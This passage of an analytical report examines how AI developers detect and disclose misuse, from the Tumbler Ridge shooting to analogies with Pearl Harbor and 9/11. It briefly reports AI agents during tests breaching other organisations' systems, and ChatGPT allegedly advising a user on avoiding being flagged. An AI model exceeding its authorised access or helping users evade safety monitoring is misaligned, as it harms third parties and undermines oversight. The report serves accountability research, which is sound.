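Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a security company, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He said Anthropic had not answered. If nobody was responsible for reviewing them, the three months are better evidence of how the company assigned the work than of how difficult the breaches were to spot.

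An earlier letter from Casar had asked when each test began, when the model got into another company's systems, when Anthropic learned of it, and when Anthropic first contacted the affected companies. In September he was still asking for a complete timeline.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the main cases, with "not disclosed" where the developer's published account gives no date. The last column describes the reported harm that had occurred by the time the developer acted.

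| Case | Activity began | Developer noticed | Told victims or authorities | Public learned | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | | | | | |
| GTG-2002, extortion | Not disclosed | June 2025 | Not disclosed | August 2025 | At least 17 organisations targeted |
| GTG-1002, espionage | Not disclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached |
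| GTG-20006, espionage | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 September 2026 | Mail records stolen from at least eight organisations |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, extortion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Told both, dates not disclosed | 10 September 2026 | Over a terabyte of data stolen from one company alone |
| GTG-50029, hacktivism | Not disclosed (active in spring 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 September 2026 | At least 14 organisations breached |
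| Russian drone software | Mid-May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10 September 2026 | Code running on test hardware |
| Chikungunya research platform | Not disclosed | May 2026 | May 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Flagged requests blocked, research continued |
| **Unauthorised agent action** | | | | | |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 (early sign in late May) | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face found the breach itself | 16 July 2026 | One company breached |
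| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 (the earliest) | 23–30 July 2026 | No date in Casar's letters | 30 July 2026 | Three organisations breached |

None of the misuse cases has both a start date and a date on which the developer noticed, so the detection delay cannot be calculated for any of them, even the best-documented cases that Anthropic has published. Both agent incidents have the two dates, partly because OpenAI published a technical report and a member of Congress pressed Anthropic for answers. The delay was nine days in one incident, or about seven weeks counting from the sign in late May, and roughly three months in the other.

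Anthropic may not always know when an operation began using its API. If the operation ran for months before staff investigated, the logs of its first unflagged requests will have expired. Account and billing records could still help to date it, but if the attacker used a stolen key, they mostly show when the real customer signed up. Anthropic may also have good reason to withhold a date it knows, since the date could help an attacker work out which action led to detection.

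The public usually learned of misuse months after the developer did, about two months later for GTG-1002 and more than three for the chikungunya platform. A delay in telling the public is less worrying than a similar delay in telling victims. Anthropic says it shared information privately with authorities and other companies where appropriate, and a bank that receives a list of hostile internet addresses this way doesn't need to wait for the public report. But a small organisation that isn't on anyone's contact list has to wait, and by the time it can check its systems against the published addresses, the attackers may have moved to new ones.

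### Why the cases give no detection rate

The table includes only misuse that somebody found. A developer's detection rate is the share of all misuse that it finds, and this can't be calculated from the reports. They include only some of the cases developers found, and nobody knows how much misuse there was in total. A developer that finds only a small share could still publish a long report if enough people misused its models, and readers might mistake the report's length for vigilance.

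The same problem distorts the delays. Suppose criminals start 100 campaigns on a developer's model. The company notices 40 within a week and another 20 after two months, and it never notices the remaining 40. It noticed two-thirds of the 60 campaigns it knows about within a week, so it could truthfully say that it usually detects misuse in a week or less, even though it detected only 40% of all 100 campaigns in that time.

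If a company publishes only its ten most striking cases, most will probably be cases that took long to detect, because campaigns that run for two months tend to do more damage. Readers will then conclude that detection usually takes two months. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, and that they aren't typical misuse. This selection bias can make a developer look either better or worse than it is, and readers can't tell which.

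Tips from outside can partly get around the problem. Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations, one after a tip from researchers who track the Russian Wagner group, and one after the tip from OpenAI about Kenya. These figures don't show what share of all operations Anthropic finds without help, because they leave out any that nobody discovered.

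A more useful figure would be the share of outside tips that concern accounts the company has already banned. If outsiders reported 20 operations and Anthropic had already caught 14, that would suggest a detection rate of about 70%, provided the 20 were a fair sample of all operations. They probably wouldn't be, because researchers and journalists mostly notice operations that reach the public, and those may also be easier for the developer to spot. The share would still be better evidence than a list of successes. Anthropic mentions tips that led it to something new, but doesn't count tips about accounts it had already dealt with.

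Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. Because the search covered a fixed period, it comes closer to giving a rate than a collection of alerts does. But the search could include only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions, and several of the researchers in its case studies had hidden their locations.

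The absence of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards, and says that one Chinese company tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities and gave up. This is some evidence that the safeguards work. The absence of known cases is also more informative for these models than for others, because Anthropic's retention rule for them lets it compare requests over time. But if an attacker had passed as an honest security tester on Fable, the report would look the same as if there had been no attacker.

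## Why were police not told about the Tumbler Ridge attacker in 2025?

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and considered telling the police, but OpenAI banned it without doing so. On 10 February 2026 she shot dead her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

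In Anthropic's hacking cases, the main uncertainty was how soon the company noticed. In this case, OpenAI noticed about eight months before the attack but decided not to tell police.

OpenAI found a second account belonging to the attacker only after her name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which responded to the shooting, later filed court papers that date some of what followed. According to CityNews' *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026), the FBI told Canadian investigators on 15 February that OpenAI had located two accounts. On 20 February, police read in the Wall Street Journal that one of them had gone through an internal review the previous June. On 6 March, a judge gave OpenAI 14 days to hand over the records of both. Much of the papers is redacted, so OpenAI may have told police about the review before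 the newspaper did. But even with eight people dead and the attacker's name in the news, word of the accounts took up to five days to reach Canadian investigators, and it came through the FBI.

### Who decided against a referral?

OpenAI explained why it had not told police in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that people had reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. She said that, based on what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral, and she did not mention any disagreement.

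According to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, the Wall Street Journal reported that a group of OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police, and that company leaders then decided the case fell short of the threshold. The magazine says OpenAI later confirmed this sequence of events. A longer Mother Jones investigation, *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), adds that some worried employees had urged the company to alert the authorities.

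Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), they claim that a safety team recommended a referral to police, that leaders vetoed it, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. No court has tested these claims.

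| | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal, as Mother Jones relays it | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system flagged | A breach of the usage policy | Scenarios involving gun violence | Gun violence and attack planning |
| What staff wanted | Not stated | Some urged a referral | The safety team recommended a referral |
| Who decided | Not stated, but not Lehane | Company leaders | Company leaders, with Lehane in charge |
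| Why they decided against it | No credible and imminent planning | The case didn't meet the threshold | To protect the company's reputation |

Kwon's denial doesn't rule out that another executive overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs may be relying partly on the same newspaper report, so their agreement with it may not be independent evidence. Still, OpenAI's confirmation makes it fairly safe to believe that staff debated a referral. The motive for not making one is much less certain. Kwon rejects the idea that the people who made these decisions don't prioritise safety, and leaders could have declined the referral because they thought the case didn't meet the threshold.

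How privileged access could have helped depends on what the investigators thought. If they wanted to call the police, another reader would have helped only if that reader had the authority to do so. If they saw only disturbing fiction, a reader with different training might have seen a threat. The first possibility fits the reports better, and it also fits the wider dispute over referrals at OpenAI that summer.

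### The referral threshold, then and now

In 2025 OpenAI told police about a user only if it found planning that was both credible and imminent. It was right that no attack was imminent, since the attack came eight months later, but a rule that requires imminence excludes most early warnings.

The conversations may have been more specific than O'Leary's letter suggests. In September 2026 Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over a discussion of attacking a famous shopping mall. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that the magazine didn't describe its sources. If the magazine is right, the user had named a real target, and OpenAI must have found the case lacking in some other way, perhaps because she gave no date or because reviewers doubted that she meant it. She attacked somewhere else, so police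 who took the threat literally would have guarded the wrong building, and the most useful thing OpenAI could have given them was her identity.

OpenAI has since made its criteria for police referral more flexible, so a user can meet them without stating a target, means and time. O’Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

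This admission is significant because it means the logs contained enough to justify a warning and the company's own rule prevented one. But it is easy to say after the attack, and outsiders can't check it. The public wording has changed little, from imminent and credible "planning" to imminent and credible "risk". A reviewer who thought in June 2025 that nothing was imminent could think the same under the new wording. After a video call with Altman in March, Solomon wanted to know what the new protocols were and how they determined that a threat was imminent, according to Castanet's *Should OpenAI apologize to Tumbler Ridge residents for not reporting mass shooter* (2026).

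The steep rise in OpenAI's referrals since then suggests that the change is real. A better test would be to give reviewers a batch of old flagged conversations, including hers, without telling them what any of the users later did. The claim would be much more convincing if they picked out her account and dismissed most of the others.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so this work must have started before the attack. She doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before February, OpenAI would have referred the account had it applied them to the old case, and it evidently still had the account's records.

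A developer could prevent this by re-examining earlier bans whenever it lowers its threshold. That would mean rereading some users' conversations, and it would work only while the company still has them. Reviewers could reduce the work by starting with cases where staff had argued for a referral. O'Leary doesn't include such a review among OpenAI's commitments.

Her commitments mostly concern other parts of the process. OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. It will also direct distressed users to helplines in their own country. The direct contacts should speed up disclosure, but slow disclosure wasn't the problem in June 2025, when the company had decided not to disclose anything.

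### What the ban did to OpenAI's view of the user

After the ban, OpenAI could see her activity again once she opened the second account, but it didn't know the account was hers. According to O'Leary, the company's system for identifying people who return after a ban failed to detect her.

Mother Jones reports that the attacker repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026, and dates one conversation to September. OpenAI had closed her first account by then, so that conversation must have taken place on another. The September article also claimed that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

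The second account could have given reviewers much of the evidence they lacked when they assessed the first. In June they had a teenager's violent scenarios, which many harmless people also write. Over the following months, someone reading both accounts would have seen an interest in violence that continued after a ban, along with practical questions about guns. This is better evidence of a credible threat, though it would have looked less striking at the time.

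A ban stops the model from helping on that account, and few people would want a developer to keep serving a user it considers dangerous. But the user also learns from the ban that someone has noticed, and she may then choose her words more carefully or move to a service that has no record of her. If the developer also tells the police, they can follow up after the developer can no longer monitor her. OpenAI banned the attacker in June without telling the police, so nobody was watching her afterwards.

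OpenAI could instead have left the account open and watched it. ChatGPT would then have kept answering her, perhaps with stricter limits, and OpenAI would have found this even harder to defend if she had attacked in July. Referring her to police when it banned the account would have avoided that problem.

OpenAI said in April 2026 that after banning a user it may also take steps to detect and stop new accounts opened by that person, but it gave no figures for how often this works. OpenAI would have to recognise the person, which may be difficult if she signs up with a new email address and writes more cautiously.

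OpenAI also had only part of the evidence. In a complaint that no court has tested, an FBI agent alleges that James Bryant, who lives in Washington state, spoke with the attacker on Discord, an online chat platform, every day for the six months before the attack. CityNews' *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026) reports that the agent accuses Bryant of encouraging and advising her. Bryant has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy to murder. If the complaint is accurate, some of the clearest evidence of her plans was in Discord's records, which an auditor at OpenAI would not have seen.

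### What the police already knew

The police had known about her for years. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) quotes Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commander in British Columbia, as saying that officers had visited the home several times over concerns about her mental health. They apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and sometimes she went to hospital. The FBI agent adds that she had been in an institution after setting fire to her room.

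Police had also seized guns from the home under the Criminal Code "a couple of years ago" and returned them after the owner successfully petitioned a court, according to Global News' *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter’s mother were legal* (2026). In August 2024 the attacker's mother posted a photo on Facebook of a cabinet that held eight guns. She had a valid firearms licence, and McDonald believed that her daughter's licence had expired that year. The courts have sealed documents that could explain why police took the guns and gave them back, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history of Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

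OpenAI and the police therefore each had information that would have made the other's more alarming. OpenAI had the attacker's violent scenarios but presumably knew little about her. The RCMP knew of mental health crises and guns in the same home, but nothing it has made public suggests that officers knew she was writing about shooting people. A reviewer who saw only the scenarios could reasonably doubt them, while an officer who knew the home's history would have had more reason to take them seriously.

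This weakens the case for leaving the judgement entirely to the developer. OpenAI's staff could not have learned of the earlier gun seizure from the chats unless the attacker had mentioned it. An outside auditor with full access to the company's records would have had the same difficulty.

It is unclear whether she used a gun that police had once held. On 13 February the RCMP said it had never seized either of the two main guns before the attack. The FBI agent's complaint partly contradicts this. Global News' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports his allegation that she told Bryant in December 2025 about a gun that police had confiscated and that she planned to use in the attack. Bryant's lawyers claim that the RCMP returned it and that she did use it, according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later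 used in Tumbler Ridge*. An RCMP spokesman, asked about this in November, said that a publication ban covered the firearms.

### Would a referral have stopped the attack?

There was enough time to warn police. OpenAI closed the account in June, so the warning window was at least 225 days. In the invented case used earlier to explain the timing test, the five steps took 18 days in total. They could have taken twelve times as long and still finished before 10 February.

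With a referral, the police could have visited her and asked about the messages. If the facts justified it, they could also have considered taking her for a mental health assessment and seizing guns from the household, as they had done before. Canada's "red flag" laws allow the removal of guns when there are concerns about someone's mental health. OpenAI's records would have added to whatever evidence the police had, but whether they would have been enough depends on what the chats said.

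Neither measure was certain to last until February. She had come home after her earlier assessments, and the guns had gone back to their owner. If police had taken her to hospital in July and a doctor had released her the next day, she would still have had more than six months to prepare. But as far as is publicly known, earlier police visits concerned her mental health, so a referral from OpenAI would have given police new evidence that she was thinking about killing other people. That weakens the argument OpenAI could make that one more report would have changed nothing because police already knew a good deal and hadn't prevented the attack.

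A referral could perhaps most plausibly have mattered through its effect on access to guns. According to Global News, Bryant's lawyers say that she had no access to guns for part of the six months before the attack, and that the RCMP then returned the weapons it had seized. If this is true, the return came after OpenAI's review in June. A referral would have been in the police files when the guns' owner asked for them back, and the police could have used it to oppose the request. The RCMP's statements don't give a date for the return, and Bryant's lawyers have an interest in portraying the plan as a fantasy for as long as possible. If the RCMP is right that it had never seized the main guns used in the attack, keeping the others would have helped less, unless officers had also found the main ones.

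The chance that a referral would have prevented the attack can be broken down like this:

P(prevented) = P(police identify her) × P(they intervene) × P(the intervention still works in February)

Nobody has good estimates for these. Invented values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 give about 22%. Someone who thinks police would almost certainly have removed the guns and kept them might set the last two at 0.9 and 0.8, which gives about 65%. Someone who expects they would have made one visit and closed the file might choose 0.3 and 0.1, which gives less than 3%.

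The lawyers for British Columbia reasonably write that a single call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". It would be much harder to show that a call probably would have prevented it. But a company deciding whether to make a referral doesn't need to expect it to work. A 22% chance of saving eight lives would be worth a phone call, even if most such calls turned out to be about harmless people. A separate and harder question is how many harmless people a company should be willing to report for one such chance.

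### The chats in court

The guardians of a 12-year-old who survived a gunshot to the head sued in British Columbia in March 2026 (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options*, 2026). Seven suits followed in California in April, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to a news report on the website of the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson. Altman apologised to the town in a public letter for the failure to report the account, after Solomon and the province's premier, David Eby, had both called for an apology.

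On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own suit in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province had asked OpenAI for the attacker's chats and the company had refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Seven months after the attack, the provincial government still couldn't read the conversations, although a judge had ordered OpenAI in March to give them to the police. The RCMP said in September that every company it had sent requests to had complied.

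*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the victims' lawsuits belong in British Columbia, because witnesses and records are there and the case involves the province's police, schools and mental health services. This is a fair point about what police would have done if OpenAI had told them, since that evidence is in Canada. But Sharma replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States, and the evidence about that decision is mostly in OpenAI's own files.

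The company also tried to keep the chats sealed. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release with narrow redactions, some of which cover advice about weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law. Corley noted that the RCMP hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling is about sealing court documents, so it doesn't decide when a developer may warn the police.

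The chats from the first account should show how specific the attacker's messages were, and so whether it was reasonable to see no credible plan in them. To find out who recommended or refused a referral to police, the plaintiffs would also need the reviewers' notes, staff messages and the company's record of its decision, or testimony from the people involved.

A coroner's inquest may also question some of them. British Columbia's chief coroner announced it on 3 March, with a jury of five to seven people who can recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, according to Global News' *Inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting will go ahead, B.C. chief coroner says*. It will cover mental health care, access to weapons and the role of AI. Western Standard's *Heavily redacted Tumbler Ridge documents leave response timelines, footage and online activity* reported in August that the inquest's timing depended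 on the police and the coroner finishing their investigations. The province's public safety minister said in May that the police investigation was in its final stages, but it was still going on in October, when US prosecutors charged Bryant.

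## Why do organisations fail to act on warnings they already hold?

OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages months before the shooting, and the company told nobody. Governments have also failed to act on warnings before surprise attacks, and historians and official inquiries have seen far more of the evidence in those cases than outsiders have seen in OpenAI's. They give several reasons why warnings go unused, and better access to records would help with only some of them.

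### True signals among false ones

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, came as a surprise in December 1941, even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter blamed what she called noise, the mass of incomplete and conflicting reports that hid the few that mattered.

A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* gives three reasons why American officials failed to act on warnings about Pearl Harbor. Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. No attack had followed earlier warnings, so people took new ones less seriously. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

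More readers would help an organisation get through its reports, but wouldn't necessarily make it believe them. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book attributes the danger more to a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for a few familiar threats, than to unskilled reading. An extra analyst who shared those expectations would probably have set aside the same reports.

Some of the noise may have been easier to interpret than it seemed. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the case mathematically and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. Any particular attack was fairly unlikely, but would have done so much damage that even a modest increase in its probability could have been worth reporting. However, they built their model decades later, when they already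 knew which signal mattered.

American intelligence agencies developed a method for this problem over the following decades. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, choose telltale signs of each plan, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report on al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center hadn't done this for hijacked aircraft. One obvious sign would have been possible terrorists learning to fly large jets. The FBI came across such evidence twice that summer, but nobody had identified it beforehand as a warning sign.

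### Records split between offices

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents in New York. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending civil aviation schools in Arizona, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, was sending them. He recommended listing such schools, contacting them, discussing the theory with intelligence agencies and seeking visa information on applicants. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, reports that nobody acted on his recommendations. The managers he addressed the memo to didn't see it until after the attacks.

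A month later, Zacarias Moussaoui began training on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota, although he knew little about flying. The local FBI agent suspected that he might be planning a hijacking, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. FBI headquarters now had both the memo and the Moussaoui case, but nobody there connected them. On 23 August the CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it an FBI matter and didn't raise it with the White House or the FBI, whose acting director first heard of the arrest on 11 September.

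A simple calculation shows how much a division of this kind can matter. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a suspect is planning an attack. There are three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if he is planning one as if he isn't. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by five for each piece:

One piece: 2:98 × 5 = 10:98, or about 9%

All three: 2:98 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 250:98, or about 72%

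Three offices with one piece each could all reasonably set the case aside, while one person with all three would be alarmed. (If all three pieces came from the same rumour, they would justify much less alarm.)

The available warnings might not have been enough to reveal the 9/11 plot. The 9/11 Commission doesn't believe acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered it, since the memo's author was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft. But acting on the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

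Bringing together the people who hold different parts of a warning doesn't always help either. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had an American visa. On 11 June 2001 a CIA analyst who knew this attended a meeting where FBI agents looked at photographs that included Mihdhar. The agents wanted to know why the photographs had been taken. The analyst didn't volunteer what he knew, and later said he wasn't authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting.

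### Thresholds

The agents in Minneapolis wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. They feared they had too little evidence for an ordinary criminal warrant, so they sought one under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required probable cause to believe that he was an agent of a "foreign power". French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's national security lawyers thought this was not enough and declined to submit the application.

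The agents needed only probable cause, which is far short of certainty, but they needed it about whom Moussaoui worked for. Their evidence on that was weak, although they had good reasons to fear what he might do. In June 2025 OpenAI similarly required signs that an attack was imminent when it assessed a user whose attack was eight months away.

Other officials wanted something closer to certainty. According to the 9/11 Commission, General Hugh Shelton, then America's most senior military officer, doubted the wisdom of any military action that risked American lives unless the intelligence was "actionable". The Federal Aviation Administration reacted to specific, credible threats, but most of the threat reports that summer gave few details of time, place, method or target. Attackers try to hide these details, so an organisation that waits for such details will usually act late or not at all.

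Evidence existed that could have met the threshold for searching the laptop. British officials treated the FBI's inquiry as one of many before the attacks, and British intelligence learned only on 13 September that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with American investigators, also recognised Moussaoui from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thinks either fact would have ended the dispute over the warrant.

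### No one in charge

In March 2000 the CIA learned from a cable that Mihdhar's companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. Several people in the unit that tracked bin Laden opened the cable, but none acted on it. The officer who had been following the two men had moved on to other work. According to the 9/11 Commission, one answer to the question of who had the job of managing such a case was that "everyone had the job".

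FBI and CIA staff returned to the case in August 2001 and found that Mihdhar had re-entered the United States. An FBI analyst told the New York office that she wanted the search to start as soon as possible, but she marked her formal request of 28 August "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September, 16 days before his deadline.

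### The cost of speaking

People with a warning may also have little to gain from passing it on. When another FBI agent offered to help look for Mihdhar, the same analyst told him that criminal investigators couldn't take part, and she thought he had to destroy his copy of her request. He replied that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules and that he could have joined the search.

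The Commission attributes this to confusion, and there is no need to assume that she was protecting herself. But the incentives favoured the stricter reading. She could expect blame for an improper disclosure, while the harm from silence would fall on strangers and might never be traced to her. Someone who weighs only the personal consequences will speak if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the warning is right, b is the benefit to the person who gives it and c is the cost to them. The benefit to the public doesn't appear. If p is 2%, the personal benefit would have to be more than 50 times the cost, however many lives were at stake.

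People who keep pressing a warning risk friction with colleagues each time they raise it. An agent at FBI headquarters complained that the Minneapolis office had worded its warrant request to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was exactly his intent. Even so, the office's acting head declined to take the dispute to more senior officials.

### Remedies that seem to be enough

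Moussaoui's arrest was a sensible precaution, since it ended his flight training. But the government had not searched his laptop and was preparing to deport him, which would have removed one dangerous man but left any accomplices in place. Similarly, the government put Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist on 24 August. The list could alert an embassy if they applied for a visa, or a border post if they tried to enter the country, but both men were already inside it.

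Such measures can also reassure people higher up. On 6 August President George W. Bush read that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to bin Laden, and he told the 9/11 Commission that he remembered finding this heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody had checked what the investigations covered. Banning a dangerous user can have the same effect inside an AI company, because closing the account makes the case look finished.

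### Leaders who hear and don't act

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of warning are mainly due to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less often to analysts who miss relevant data. If he is right, giving more people access to the records would mostly produce better warnings for the same unreceptive leaders.

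The events of summer 2001 only partly support his view. More than 40 articles in the president's daily intelligence briefings between 20 January and 10 September concerned bin Laden, and the one on 6 August had a title warning that he was determined to strike in the United States. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed a domestic attack again before 11 September. But the warnings they had received were general and mostly about targets abroad. They were never told about the Phoenix memo or the search for Mihdhar. Those details might have made the warnings more convincing, though they couldn't have guaranteed a response.

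Betts is also sceptical of the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, appointing a devil's advocate, or rewarding and punishing analysts. He thinks they either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems. For example, an analyst who always presents the worst case will miss fewer attacks, but leaders will soon learn to discount that analyst's warnings.

### What five years of phone records added

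One American programme came close to testing whether more access alone would help. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies under a court order and kept them for five years. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how analysts searched telephone records. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, a single search could return 40 + 40² + 40³ =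 65,640 numbers.

Intelligence agencies gave the Board, an independent bipartisan body within the US government, a list of their successes, twelve of which involved the phone records. The Board read classified files on these twelve cases, questioned officials, and asked what the records had achieved in each case and whether a narrower request could have achieved the same. It sorted the cases by how the records had helped, and some fell into more than one category.

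| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

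The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway in support of the programme. The NSA discovered that plot by monitoring an al-Qaeda courier's email, and the FBI then identified and followed the bomber. The phone records supplied one previously unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

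The strongest evidence for the programme was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man whose phone number was indirectly linked to one in Somalia. The NSA's tip led the FBI to reopen an old investigation, and a court convicted him and three others of sending money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. They hadn't been planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin without the programme.

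Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Mihdhar, who had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The NSA listened to those calls without knowing where he was. The Board replied that the government could have asked telephone companies for only the calls to the safe house, because the NSA knew its number. It added that the CIA already knew enough about Mihdhar to warn the FBI.

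The programme's defenders made a good argument that it could be useful even if it had not foiled any plots. Some officials compared it to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has yet broken in. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of two dissenting members, wrote that the programme also helped investigators rank threats and gave "peace of mind" when it revealed no domestic links, according to The New York Times' *Watchdog Report Says N.S.A. Program Is Illegal and Should End* (2014). The other, Rachel Brand, opposed closing it without an adequate alternative. She feared that the public would demand less surveillance after a leak and then blame the agencies after the next attack.

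Serious plots are rare, so a short record can't rule out that the programme could give useful warning. The Board names three attempted attacks, including the subway plot, that the programme gave no advance notice of. If it had a one-in-five chance of detecting each such plot, it would still miss all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The twelve chosen cases are stronger evidence against the programme, because even when the phone records yielded something, the FBI nearly always had the same information from another source or could have got it with a narrower request.

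### Could anyone have known?

Everyone who writes about a failed warning already knows what happened. Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage the 9/11 Commission quotes, that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear".

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. He didn't tell one group the result, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. People who hadn't been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overrated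 the one they had been told.

This should make readers more cautious about blaming whoever read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages in June 2025 or the Phoenix memo in July 2001. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator in 2001, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings.

But hindsight can't explain everything, because some people gave the warning at the time. Before the attacks, the Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. Still, investigators who read enough old messages will probably find an accurate prediction somewhere, and they have less reason to collect the wrong ones. Criticism is more reliable when it focuses on failures that would have been mistakes whatever happened next.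 Managers should see memos addressed to them, and a request that someone considers urgent shouldn't have a 30-day deadline.

### How far the comparison holds for an AI developer

An outsider with access to a developer's records could look for signs of each problem before any disaster, when hindsight can't distort the search.

| Why a warning goes unused | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
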